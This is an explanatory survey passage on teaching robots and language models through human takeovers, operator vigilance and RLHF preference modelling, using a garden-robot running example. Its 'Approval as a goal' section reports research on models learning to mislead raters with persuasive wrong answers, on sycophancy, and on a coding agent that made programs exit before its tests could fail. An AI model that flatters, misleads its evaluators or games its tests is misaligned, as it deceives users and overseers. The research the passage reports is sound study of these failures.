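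In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the person decides who is in control. Kelly and colleagues had a driver teach a car to weave between simulated parked cars. The driver took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button, and the algorithm copied only what the driver did in between. In simulation, the resulting policy left the road and hit other cars less often than policies trained with DAgger or on plain demonstrations. DAgger's results became unstable in later rounds, when the coin toss gave the robot control more and more often, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had made the driver steer worse. They also note that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks in which the expert can't spot danger and react quickly.

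### Adding a reward

A robot that only copies takeovers probably won't do much better than the person who took over. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined takeovers with a reward in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. In their system, HIL-SERL, a classifier detects from camera images when the robot has completed the task and gives it a reward. The robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary.

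The system keeps one store of demonstrations and another of experience from training. The operator's actions during a takeover go into both, but the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each update draws equally from the two stores, which gives the operator's actions extra weight. The algorithm still evaluates those actions by the reward they lead to, so the robot can abandon the operator's method if it finds a faster one.

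| Task | Training time | Success with HIL-SERL | Success with HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 100% | 95% |
| Mount a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 100% | 79% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |

Each success rate comes from 100 trials, and both methods had the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of human help. The robots trained with HIL-SERL also worked faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the other method.

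Luo and colleagues tested whether the takeovers mattered by replacing them with more demonstrations, 200 in all. The success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard panel, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Takeovers therefore seem most useful in slow, precise work. The researchers considered live correction impractical for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and used only demonstrations for that task.

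Later researchers have had less success with HIL-SERL, partly because they gave it less time. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) report in *Q-OIL* that, with real people taking over, it failed to learn two simulated tasks within 8,000 and 12,000 steps. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the operator's timing also significantly affected how well HIL-SERL learned, and that frequent guidance was often less effective than letting the robot explore within safe limits. In the researchers' protocol, operators do the whole task themselves for the first three to five episodes, then let the robot try until time runs out, and demonstrate again after five failures in a row. The researchers admit that people can't follow this protocol strictly.

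### Who took over, and how well

These results came from a few people who were probably well practised. Luo and colleagues credit members of their own team with carrying out the experiments. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, the same operator did all the online training. One person supervised the three single-arm tasks that Teegavarapu and colleagues ran on a real robot. A 100% success rate therefore shows what a robot can learn from a skilled operator, but the owner of a household robot may not get the same result.

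Teegavarapu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how people take over. Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, and were in control for about a fifth of the 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers judged every action with a value function from a separately trained, successful policy. By that measure, the robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. Takeovers instead came after the robot had made little progress for a while.

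Parents seem to decide in a similar way. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues watched 60 parents while their four- and five-year-olds put on unfamiliar hockey gear. Parents took over more when they thought the child less capable and when the step was harder, and less if they had read a note saying that dressing helps children learn. The researchers model the parent as updating a belief about the child's skill after every failed attempt and weighing the downside of waiting against the value of the child succeeding alone.

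Suppose the garden robot's owner values its unaided success at 1 and a takeover at 0.3, and waiting through each attempt subtracts 0.1. Letting the robot try again is worthwhile as long as she thinks it has at least a one-in-seven chance of succeeding. If her estimate starts at one in two, and each failure lowers it to one in three, one in four and so on, she takes over after six failures. If it starts at one in five and falls in the same way, she takes over after three. The same behaviour from the robot can therefore lead one owner to take over and another to keep waiting.

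Shachnai and colleagues also cite evidence that frequent takeovers make children less persistent. That finding doesn't carry over to a standard agent, which can't get discouraged. The effect of the note might carry over, since an operator who knows that the robot learns from its own attempts may wait longer before taking over, but nobody in these studies tested it with robots.

The corrections were often poor. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. The person's action was better than the one the robot would have chosen in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant and task. The controls may be partly to blame, since participants had to move an arm in three dimensions with a knob while watching two camera views. Such problems may be worse for robots with more complicated bodies. *ROVE* (2026), a system for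 humanoid robots, is designed for takeovers of mixed quality, and cites research in which a mismatch between the operator's posture and the robot's made the robot jerk at the handover and perform worse afterwards.

### Ten faulty actions before each takeover

Suppose the garden robot now drives smoothly, choosing ten small movements a second. It turns towards the roses, and the owner takes a second to notice and grab the joystick. By then the robot has carried out ten faulty actions. She spends another second steering it out.

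An algorithm that copies everything she didn't correct would learn from ten examples of driving into the roses and ten of driving out. HG-DAgger avoids this by copying only the examples of driving out.

Other algorithms treat the takeover as a punishment. RLIF, one of the methods that Teegavarapu and colleagues tested, gives a negative reward for the last action before the person steps in. If that reward is −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the first faulty action, nine steps earlier, initially has a value of −0.91. A good action ten steps before that has a value of −0.83, so the robot can hardly tell the two apart. To find out which was faulty, it has to try other actions from the same places, which the punishment was meant to make unnecessary.

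The designer could instead mark the last ten actions as faulty. If the owner took half a second to step in, this would wrongly include five good actions. If she took two seconds, it would miss ten faulty ones. If she took over because the robot had been hesitating for half a minute, there may be no single faulty action. The fixed delays that designers use for late praise have the same weakness, but here the delay also depends on the owner's patience.

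HIL-SERL doesn't label the ten actions, so the robot has to learn from the reward whether they were good. But a rescue can make them look good. If the owner steers the robot out of the roses and all the way to the door, the robot learns that it can reach the door from the roses. This is probably one reason why Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, which they say make the robot overestimate its prospects, especially early in training. They recommend short, specific corrections.

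Q-OIL, the method Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, gives a bonus for each action the person takes during a takeover, to encourage the robot to try the same actions. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and a takeover lasts 20 actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses add up to 9.1, while completing the task is worth at most 1. An ordinary algorithm would pass this value back to the faulty actions that led to the takeover, and the robot would learn to repeat them. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two sets of value estimates. The first set guides the robot's choices and includes the bonus for the current action. For the value of all later steps, it uses the second set, which includes only the task's own rewards. The faulty actions therefore get no credit for the bonuses that come after them. When the researchers merged the two sets, the robot succeeded less often as the bonus grew.

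On two tasks with a two-armed robot, Q-OIL succeeded more often and needed less help than a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning. It put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials, while the other method never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of trials, compared with 30% for the other method, though each method had only ten trials on this task. The operator controlled the robot for 18% of Q-OIL's training on the first task and 11% on the second, compared with 25% and 24% for the other method.

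### What long watching does to people

All these methods depend on someone watching the agent. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, studied how well people keep watch over long periods, because wartime radar operators were missing submarines. Observers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

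People are even more likely to miss something when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

People also stop checking a machine that seems dependable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed the same, but about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. In another experiment, people whose only task was to watch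 the gauges caught nearly all of the missed faults.

People need time to take over, even when they know they must. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They typically took between four and five seconds, or about six if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 25. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed longer, about 35 to 40 seconds, to steady their steering. If robot operators are similar, their first actions after taking over are poor examples for an agent to copy, and a short takeover may consist entirely of such actions.

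### When the machine being watched keeps improving

The machines in these experiments didn't learn, but a robot in training does, so its operator's job changes. At first the robot makes many mistakes, which keep the operator busy and leave little chance for their attention to lapse. In HIL-SERL, the share of steps under human control eventually fell to zero, so over one to two and a half hours the operator went from driving the robot to only watching it. Mackworth's observers had begun to miss signals well before that much time had passed.

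It isn't clear how much the owner's declining attention harms learning. Suppose that early on the robot goes wrong in 10% of its drives and the owner catches 90% of these. Later it goes wrong in 1% and she catches only 60%. The share of faulty drives among those she leaves alone falls from 1.1% to 0.4%. Treating her silence as approval therefore becomes safer even though she is paying less attention, because the robot makes far fewer mistakes.

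However, the supervisor eventually has to watch many more drives for each correction. She makes one every 11 drives early on and one every 167 later. The last few faults may take most of her time, and if one of them could injure somebody, a guard who misses four in ten faults is not good enough.

The complacency experiment could mean that people supervising a learning agent will stay alert, or that they will start to miss its faults. Changing reliability kept people alert in that study, and a learner's reliability does change, but it mostly improves, so the operator ends up with a machine that hardly ever fails. Luo's operators also had only one robot to watch, like the people who caught nearly all the faults. An owner cooking dinner by the window is more like the volunteers who also had to steer and manage fuel. None of the robot studies above measured how many faults their operators missed,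 so for now it is a reasonable guess that the findings on fixed machines apply to learning ones.

This gap also affects how we should read the robot results, because fewer takeovers can mean either that the robot has improved or that the operator has stopped noticing its mistakes. Luo and colleagues' final trials rule out the second explanation for their robots, but a drop in takeovers during training does not. The share of steps under human control is also a poor measure of effort, because an operator who steers for 11% of an hour still has to be present for the whole hour.

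### Designing for an operator who drifts off

Shorter shifts have the most direct support. Mackworth found that observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest maintained their initial performance. A robot can pause its training without harm while the person supervising it rests, whereas a radar station had to keep watch continuously.

In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people who took back an automated task for ten minutes were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards. The garden robot's owner could likewise drive it herself occasionally, and the robot could use her driving as a demonstration.

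Another option is to let software do much of the watching. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, consider the human labour prohibitive in complex real-world applications. *UniIntervene* (2026) gives part of the job to a program and reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five real tasks, with an 8.6% higher average success rate. Its success rates come from 20 trials per task, so the reduction in interventions is the more convincing result. But a program that handles the common faults leaves the person with the rare ones, which are the hardest to stay alert for. The successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps human override as a safety layer, and the monitoring experiments suggest that this layer will be weakest after the program has worked well for a long time.

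Teegavarapu and colleagues used a two-armed robot whose control arms copy its movements while it works alone, so they are already in the right position when the operator grabs them. This should prevent the jerk that *ROVE* warns about, although the researchers didn't test the robot without this feature.

Where a mistake would be serious, the designer shouldn't rely on the operator's reactions. The garden robot moves at 30 centimetres a second, so it travels 30 centimetres if its owner is alert and reacts within a second, but about a metre and a half if she takes five seconds, like a typical driver in the simulator. Slowing the robot near the roses shortens both distances. A hard limit on where the robot can go, like the box to which Teegavarapu and colleagues confined their robot arm, works even when she is indoors.

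## Collecting comparisons and ratings from many people

A company that sells garden robots can teach them before selling them, since it can't put an alert operator beside each one. It can record a robot at work, show pairs of clips to a few hundred paid raters, and ask which clip in each pair is better. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of language models do the same with written answers instead of clips. The raters are still teachers, but hardly any of the experiments in earlier sections had people teach under these conditions.

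### From comparisons to a trained agent

To train a language model with RLHF, developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate answers written by people. This model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters choose the better one. The developers use the choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They then use reinforcement learning to make the agent's answers score higher. The agent usually maximizes

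score − β × log(p_now / p_before)

Here p_now is the probability that the agent gives this answer now, p_before is the probability that it would have given the same answer before this stage, and β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for changing. Without this penalty, the agent tends to drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly because raters never saw anything like them.

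The reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, so raters need to judge only a small fraction of them. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip in 2017 from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour.

Unlike someone teaching their own robot, a rater never sees the agent learn, so she can't repeat a lesson or move on to a harder one. Somebody else chooses the examples she judges, and the reward model is trained on her answers together with those of hundreds of other people. Metz and colleagues consider comparisons a very limited form of feedback.

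Comparisons avoid two problems with praise. A generous rater and a stern one can give the same answer, because neither has to say how good a clip is. Comparisons also work if raters come to expect more of the agent as it improves, because they can still pick the better of two good clips.

Raters may choose differently because they know that an agent will learn from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool had people accept or refuse a share of some money. Those who believed they were training an AI refused more unfair offers, at their own expense. But the people who trained Tetris agents gave about as much feedback whether or not they knew they were teaching. Knowing that an agent will learn from them may therefore affect what people want to convey more than how much feedback they give.

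### A formula from the study of perception

To learn from the raters' choices, the reward model needs a formula that links its scores to those choices. The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical differences feel to people. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone assumed that when someone compares two things, such as two weights, the impression each one makes varies a little from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the weights are almost equal, she will often judge the lighter one to be heavier. How often her answers vary therefore shows how far apart the weights feel. Thurstone used the same method for things that have no physical scale, such as the seriousness of crimes.

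He assumed that the impressions vary along a bell curve. RLHF usually relies on a very similar formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two clips have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If one clip scores one point higher, its chance of being chosen is 73%, and at two points higher it is 88%. To train the reward model, the algorithm adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss is the average of −log P over those choices. A model that gives each clip a 50% chance in every comparison has a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69.

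Disagreement among raters helps the algorithm estimate how far apart two scores should be. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, it can infer that A scores one point higher than B. If all of them prefer A, it can infer the order but not the distance, and the formula keeps pushing the two scores further apart.

### What people compare when they compare two clips

The formula doesn't specify what a clip's score stands for, so designers have to choose a preference model, which describes what people consider when deciding which of two behaviours they prefer. Most designers have assumed that people add up the rewards within each clip.

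Suppose the garden robot earns 1 point for each fallen apple it collects, and could collect ten before dark from where it stands. In clip A, it picks up three and then rolls down a bank, where it can reach only three more. It can now collect at most six that day, so it has forfeited four points. In clip B, it picks up one apple and reaches the tree, where it can collect nine more, so it has forfeited nothing.

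If people go by the points earned in the clip, the score difference is 3 − 1 = 2, and the formula predicts that they will prefer A with a probability of 0.88. The alternative is that they go by regret, which for a task without chance events is

regret = best possible total from the start − (points in the clip + best possible total from where it ends)

Clip A has a regret of 10 − (3 + 3) = 4, and clip B has a regret of 10 − (1 + 9) = 0. Lower regret is better, so the formula predicts that people will prefer B with a probability of 0.98. An algorithm that wrongly assumes people count points would infer from their choice of B that the apples in clip A are worth less than the single apple in clip B.

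Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested which model describes people better. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost a small amount. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

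The loss was 0.62 for the points model and 0.57 for the regret model. This means the models typically assigned probabilities of about 54% and 57% to the choices people made, compared with 50% for guessing. The regret model fits people's choices better, but neither model fits them well. Rewards learned with the regret model also tended to lead to better driving, even though the researchers had collected an extra set of comparisons solely to help the points model, which had done worse than random driving without them.

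The extra comparisons addressed a weakness in the model based on points that is unrelated to psychology. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the door. If we add 2 to every reward, it gains 1 point per step instead, and its best policy is never to arrive. But any two clips of equal length gain the same number of extra points, so the difference between their totals stays the same and the model predicts the same choices. The algorithm can't learn from any number of such comparisons whether the robot should go to the door. The model based on regret doesn't have this problem, because adding 2 to every reward changes which course is best. A designer who wants to keep the simpler model based on points needs to include pairs in which one clip ends early, at the door.

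To use regret, the algorithm has to work out the best possible total reward from each situation, and do so again whenever its estimate of the reward changes. The regret model also assumes that raters recognize the best course when they see it. The van task was deliberately hard in this respect, since people could easily spot bad driving but often couldn't tell which route was best.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that if people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes they judge by points, the algorithm learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one available, rather than a reward. COACH interprets praise similarly, but compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour instead of the best action. An agent can use the values learned from preferences as they are if it picks the highest-rated action at each step, but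 adding them up is risky. The best action should be worth exactly zero, so estimates slightly above zero on every step of a loop would create a positive reward cycle.

The distinction matters less for a chatbot because its developers usually treat a whole answer as a single action, so there are no later steps for it to make worse. It would matter again if raters compared segments of a long task, such as two hours of work by a coding agent that has made quick progress by writing code it will have to rewrite.

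### Changing the raters instead of the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit the formula instead of changing it. Using the same delivery task, they either displayed the points or the regret of each clip, trained people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. Instead of the ordinary question, "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes to steer people towards points, or which reflected better decision-making to steer them towards regret.

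The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended model ranks higher, without and with each change.

| Change | Towards points | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Train people, same task | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Train people, then switch to a new task | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reword the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Without intervention, people's preferences were closer to regret than to points in all four experiments, as Knox and colleagues had found, so there was more room to move them towards points. Displaying the quantity moved people towards either one, but a company can't do this in practice because it would need to know the reward it is trying to learn. Training is feasible, and it failed only for regret in the new task. Participants there found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned to count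 points, so they may have been tired.

Rewording the question is easy, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the task with tunnels that led to random places, a question designed to make people consider the expected outcome led them to judge significantly more by regret instead.

The groups were small, with ten people each in the training experiments and nine each in the wording experiment. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing a comprehension test or an attention check, including 33 of the 60 in the wording experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 in the group that learned about regret, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

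In most of the experiments, the learned rewards also produced good driving more often. The clearest exception was the group trained to count points in the original task. Their comparisons included too few clips that ended at the destination, and adding 50 artificial comparisons with such clips improved the results.

A more basic objection is that training may change what people express. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed only how participants used their values to compare clips. They could check the results because they had told participants what everything was worth, but a company doesn't know its raters' values. Some participants evidently gave answers they didn't fully believe in. Those trained to count points in the new task followed that rule in 86% of their choices but rated their agreement with it at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 6.6 for those trained in regret.

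Giving raters a rule is harmless if the rule covers everything that matters. A rater who counts apples will choose clip A, and the algorithm can learn on its own that rolling down the bank is a bad idea. But if she also dislikes the noise the robot makes in clip A, she can't express that by following a rule about apples. It is therefore safer to train raters on which stretch of behaviour to judge than on what to value.

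### Displays for comparing clips and texts

Better displays can help raters without suggesting an answer. Kompatscher and colleagues designed an interface to help raters make more comparisons and give them some say in which ones they made. It sorts clips by similarity and shows them as segments of a ring. The rater picks two groups of clips and says which is better. If one group has eight clips and the other five, the system turns the answer into eight pairs. Using all 40 possible pairs often left the robot stuck with mediocre behaviour.

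Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work trained a simulated hopping robot with this interface and with ordinary pairs, for 21 minutes each. They produced 86.7% more comparisons with the groups and got 10.8% of them wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. The groups led to a better policy in seven of the ten sessions, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the two interfaces were equally good, one would still lead to better policies in at least seven of ten sessions about a third of the time. Participants found the new interface harder to use and more mentally demanding.

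A simulation in the same paper suggests that the number of comparisons isn't the main benefit of grouping clips. When simulated raters could make only a fixed number of comparisons, grouping did significantly worse than ordinary pairs. Letting the rater choose which groups to compare did best, though not significantly better than ordinary pairs (p = 0.08). But the simulated rater chose groups by their true rewards, which no real rater knows. The researchers recommend using well-trained raters and fewer than 200 clips at a time, so the method may suit an engineer with one robot better than a crowd of raters.

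Ranking is a simpler way to get more from each rater. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking implies that A beats C. A ranking of nine answers therefore carries at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could. The developers processed all the pairs from one prompt together, which reduced the risk that the model would memorize them.

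Long texts pose a different problem, because the rater has to find how they differ. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and Weinkauf, 2025) uses a language model to split each answer into separate claims. The display fades claims that have little to do with the question and links similar ones across the two answers. In a study with 160 participants, this improved the accuracy of their choices by an average of 5%, but they took 18 seconds longer.

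Whether the extra 18 seconds are worthwhile depends on how long a comparison normally takes. If accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, each choice would carry 0.19 bits instead of 0.12, or 59% more. Raters would then provide more information per minute if an ordinary comparison took longer than about 30 seconds. The display also adds a source of error, since a rater who trusts the list of claims won't notice anything the language model left out.

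### Length, order, tiredness and disagreement

Pooling many people's answers reduces the effect of independent errors. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. Pooling doesn't correct mistakes that all the raters share.

The best-documented bias that raters share is a preference for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule of always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The rule matches 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of human ratings. Longer answers often contain more information, so part of this preference may be justified.

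RLHF turns such a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 57% of the time. The reward model will then score it log(57/43), or 0.28 points, higher. If the agent wrote both answers equally often before training, maximizing its objective makes the long one e^(0.28/β) times as likely as the short one. With β = 0.1, the agent now writes the long answer 94% of the time, although raters chose it only 57% of the time.

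Developers can correct for length, but this may not solve the problem. A blanket penalty for long answers can remove useful content. The title of *Reward Bias Substitution* refers to a further risk, which is that correcting one bias redirects the training towards others. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that correcting for length left a bias towards a second feature in place. It proposes estimating a separate bias for each rater:

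difference the rater acts on = difference in quality + b × difference in length

Here b is large for a rater who likes long answers and negative for one who prefers short ones. The method adds this term to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the agent on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The method can correct only for features the designer has listed, and it requires a record of who made each choice, which many datasets lack.

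Bias from the order of the two clips is easier to deal with. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shuffled the order for every pair and then trained on each comparison in both orders. If raters who can't decide tend to pick the clip on the left, shuffling turns that habit into random noise. It doesn't recover their opinions, so they should still have a "can't tell" button.

Tiredness is a plausible problem with less evidence behind it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state during a session might distort her choices, and how those distortions might persist through training. It also proposes a way to audit for them. Random mistakes by tired raters would mostly cancel out, but if the raters stop reading to the end and judge by length instead, their errors will all be in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration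 tasks and periodic audits to detect labels that drift over time. A company could also show each rater a few pairs twice, early and late in her shift, and check whether her answers change in a consistent direction.

Raters may disagree because they want different things, not because some of them made errors. Suppose 60% of raters like the robot to drive close to the terrace because it is quicker, and 40% want it to keep away from people. The reward model scores driving close 0.41 points higher. With β = 0.1, the robot drives close 98% of the time, and two in five customers get a robot they dislike. An owner who taught her own robot could have had what she wanted. More raters won't help, because they would only measure the 60% more precisely. The company would have to ask customers which they prefer, or train separate reward models for the two groups.

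### Learning from ordinary conversations

Users already know what they want, which paid raters have to imagine, and they reveal it in passing. Someone who replies "shorter, please" is saying that the answer was too long, not just that something was wrong with it.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method for learning from users' replies in conversation. When a reply shows that an answer was unsatisfactory, the model rewrites the answer and learns to prefer the new version. It also uses the person's earlier conversations to predict what they would like. The paper reports that the method clearly improved on strong alternatives in how well answers suited individual users. With this method, the agent no longer has to treat everyone as the same average user.

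The experiments used a fixed collection of past conversations. The paper predicts major gains from a model that keeps learning from its users while they talk to it, but does not test this. Users of such a model could see whether their remarks had any effect, which paid raters no longer can. The difficulties of live teaching would also return, since people would start to adapt to the agent's faults.

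Users' remarks are harder to interpret than a choice between two answers. "Shorter, please" may apply to this answer only, to all answers, or to answers read on a phone. Explicit ratings are clearer, but users are often reluctant to give them, according to *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025). The few who do rate answers usually do so before trying the advice, so answers that are pleasant to read have an advantage over answers that later prove right.

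### Approval as a goal

Thurstone's weights stayed the same however often people compared them, but RLHF training changes the answers in whatever direction raises the predicted judgement. Predicted approval is therefore the goal itself, which is the most serious difference from human teaching. A teacher who says "good" expects the pupil to want what she means by it and to treat her approval as evidence of that, as the robots in the cooperative games of an earlier section were designed to do. The reward maximizer that paced outside the door had the same flaw as RLHF. A language model usually can't collect praise by going in circles, because its answer ends the exchange, but it can learn to give answers that look better than they are.

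Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly. Raters who have a few minutes for each answer approve of 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is 50%. If the model then learns to write its wrong answers more persuasively, and raters approve of 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 70% even though the model still answers only half the questions correctly. The share of approved answers that are correct falls from 80% to 57%. On questions the model can't answer correctly, it can raise its approval rate only by being more persuasive.

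In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. People had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its computer programs. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that such models learn to back up wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence.

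Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for being correct. It then gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions about texts, the explanations were often unconvincing because the reward ignored their quality, and people tended to mark the answers as "unsure". Rewarding only correctness removes the incentive to mislead, but it doesn't produce answers that people can check.

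Flattery is another way to win approval. Agreement with the user's existing beliefs is among the features that best predict which answers people prefer, according to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and trials with users had looked positive. It released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

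In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more, even though the flattery left them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. If people sincerely prefer to hear that they were right, a developer can't remove this bias by recruiting more careful raters from the same population.

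Developers can measure flattery separately and train against it. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for flattery and used the score as a reward signal. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. The company ran these tests itself, for a fault it already knew about, and they don't show whether the training shifted the problem elsewhere, as corrections for length can.

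A more general safeguard is to give a few experts hours instead of minutes to judge a random sample of answers, and not train the agent on their verdicts. If the ordinary raters' approval keeps rising while the experts' verdicts stay the same, the agent is learning to please the raters without giving better answers.

### How far machines have replaced the raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, and people can unintentionally mislead them, so developers have looked for other sources of reward, such as feedback from another AI system. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a language model a list of principles and had it choose the less harmful of two answers. The model's choices replaced human judgments of harmlessness, but people still judged helpfulness. A year later, Lee and colleagues reported in *RLAIF* that AI feedback worked about as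 well as human feedback for summaries and dialogue.

An AI rater doesn't get tired and can easily compare each pair in both orders, but it has biases, including a preference for length that differs from the human one. Asking the same model five times helps less than asking five people, because its answers tend to repeat the same mistakes. AI feedback therefore replaces the raters' labour more fully than their judgement. People still have to write the principles and check against human answers that the model applies them as intended.

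The other source is a reward based on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, presented in January 2025, with simple automatic checks and no human comparisons. For R1, the version for general use, DeepSeek also used reward models trained on preferences, because no program can check whether an answer is helpful. By 2026, automatic checks had largely replaced human raters in mathematics and programming, where developers train models to reason at length.

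An agent can exploit automated tests, just as it can exploit human raters. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that learned to make a program quit before its tests could fail. But a faulty test is easier to fix than people's weakness for flattery, because a programmer who finds the fault can correct it for every future answer.

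Companies seldom publish how much of their training still depends on human raters. Research from 2026 suggests that raters' judgements remain important where people disagree or no program can check the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, still discusses raters' errors as a practical problem, and *BA-DPO* proposed its correction for individual raters a month later. A program could check whether the garden robot reached the door and stayed off the flowers, but the company would still need people to say how close to the terrace is too close. They would probably give better answers sitting on the terrace than watching a clip.

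## Testing the design with real teachers

The company can find out whether people teach better from the terrace only by trying it, and the same is true of most of the features in earlier sections. One of those features prompts people to mark, before each lesson, what the robot may not know yet. The graph experiments are a good reason to build this prompt, but they don't show that it will work in a garden. Suppose the company builds it and wants to know whether it makes the robot easier to teach.

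### Setting up the comparison

The teachers should be people who might buy the robot. The engineers who built it are easier to recruit, but they know which objects it can detect and how it learns. Researchers often recruit whoever is easy to reach. In *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024), a pilot study of a robot that requests demonstrations, all 18 participants had some experience of machine learning, and seven had a lot.

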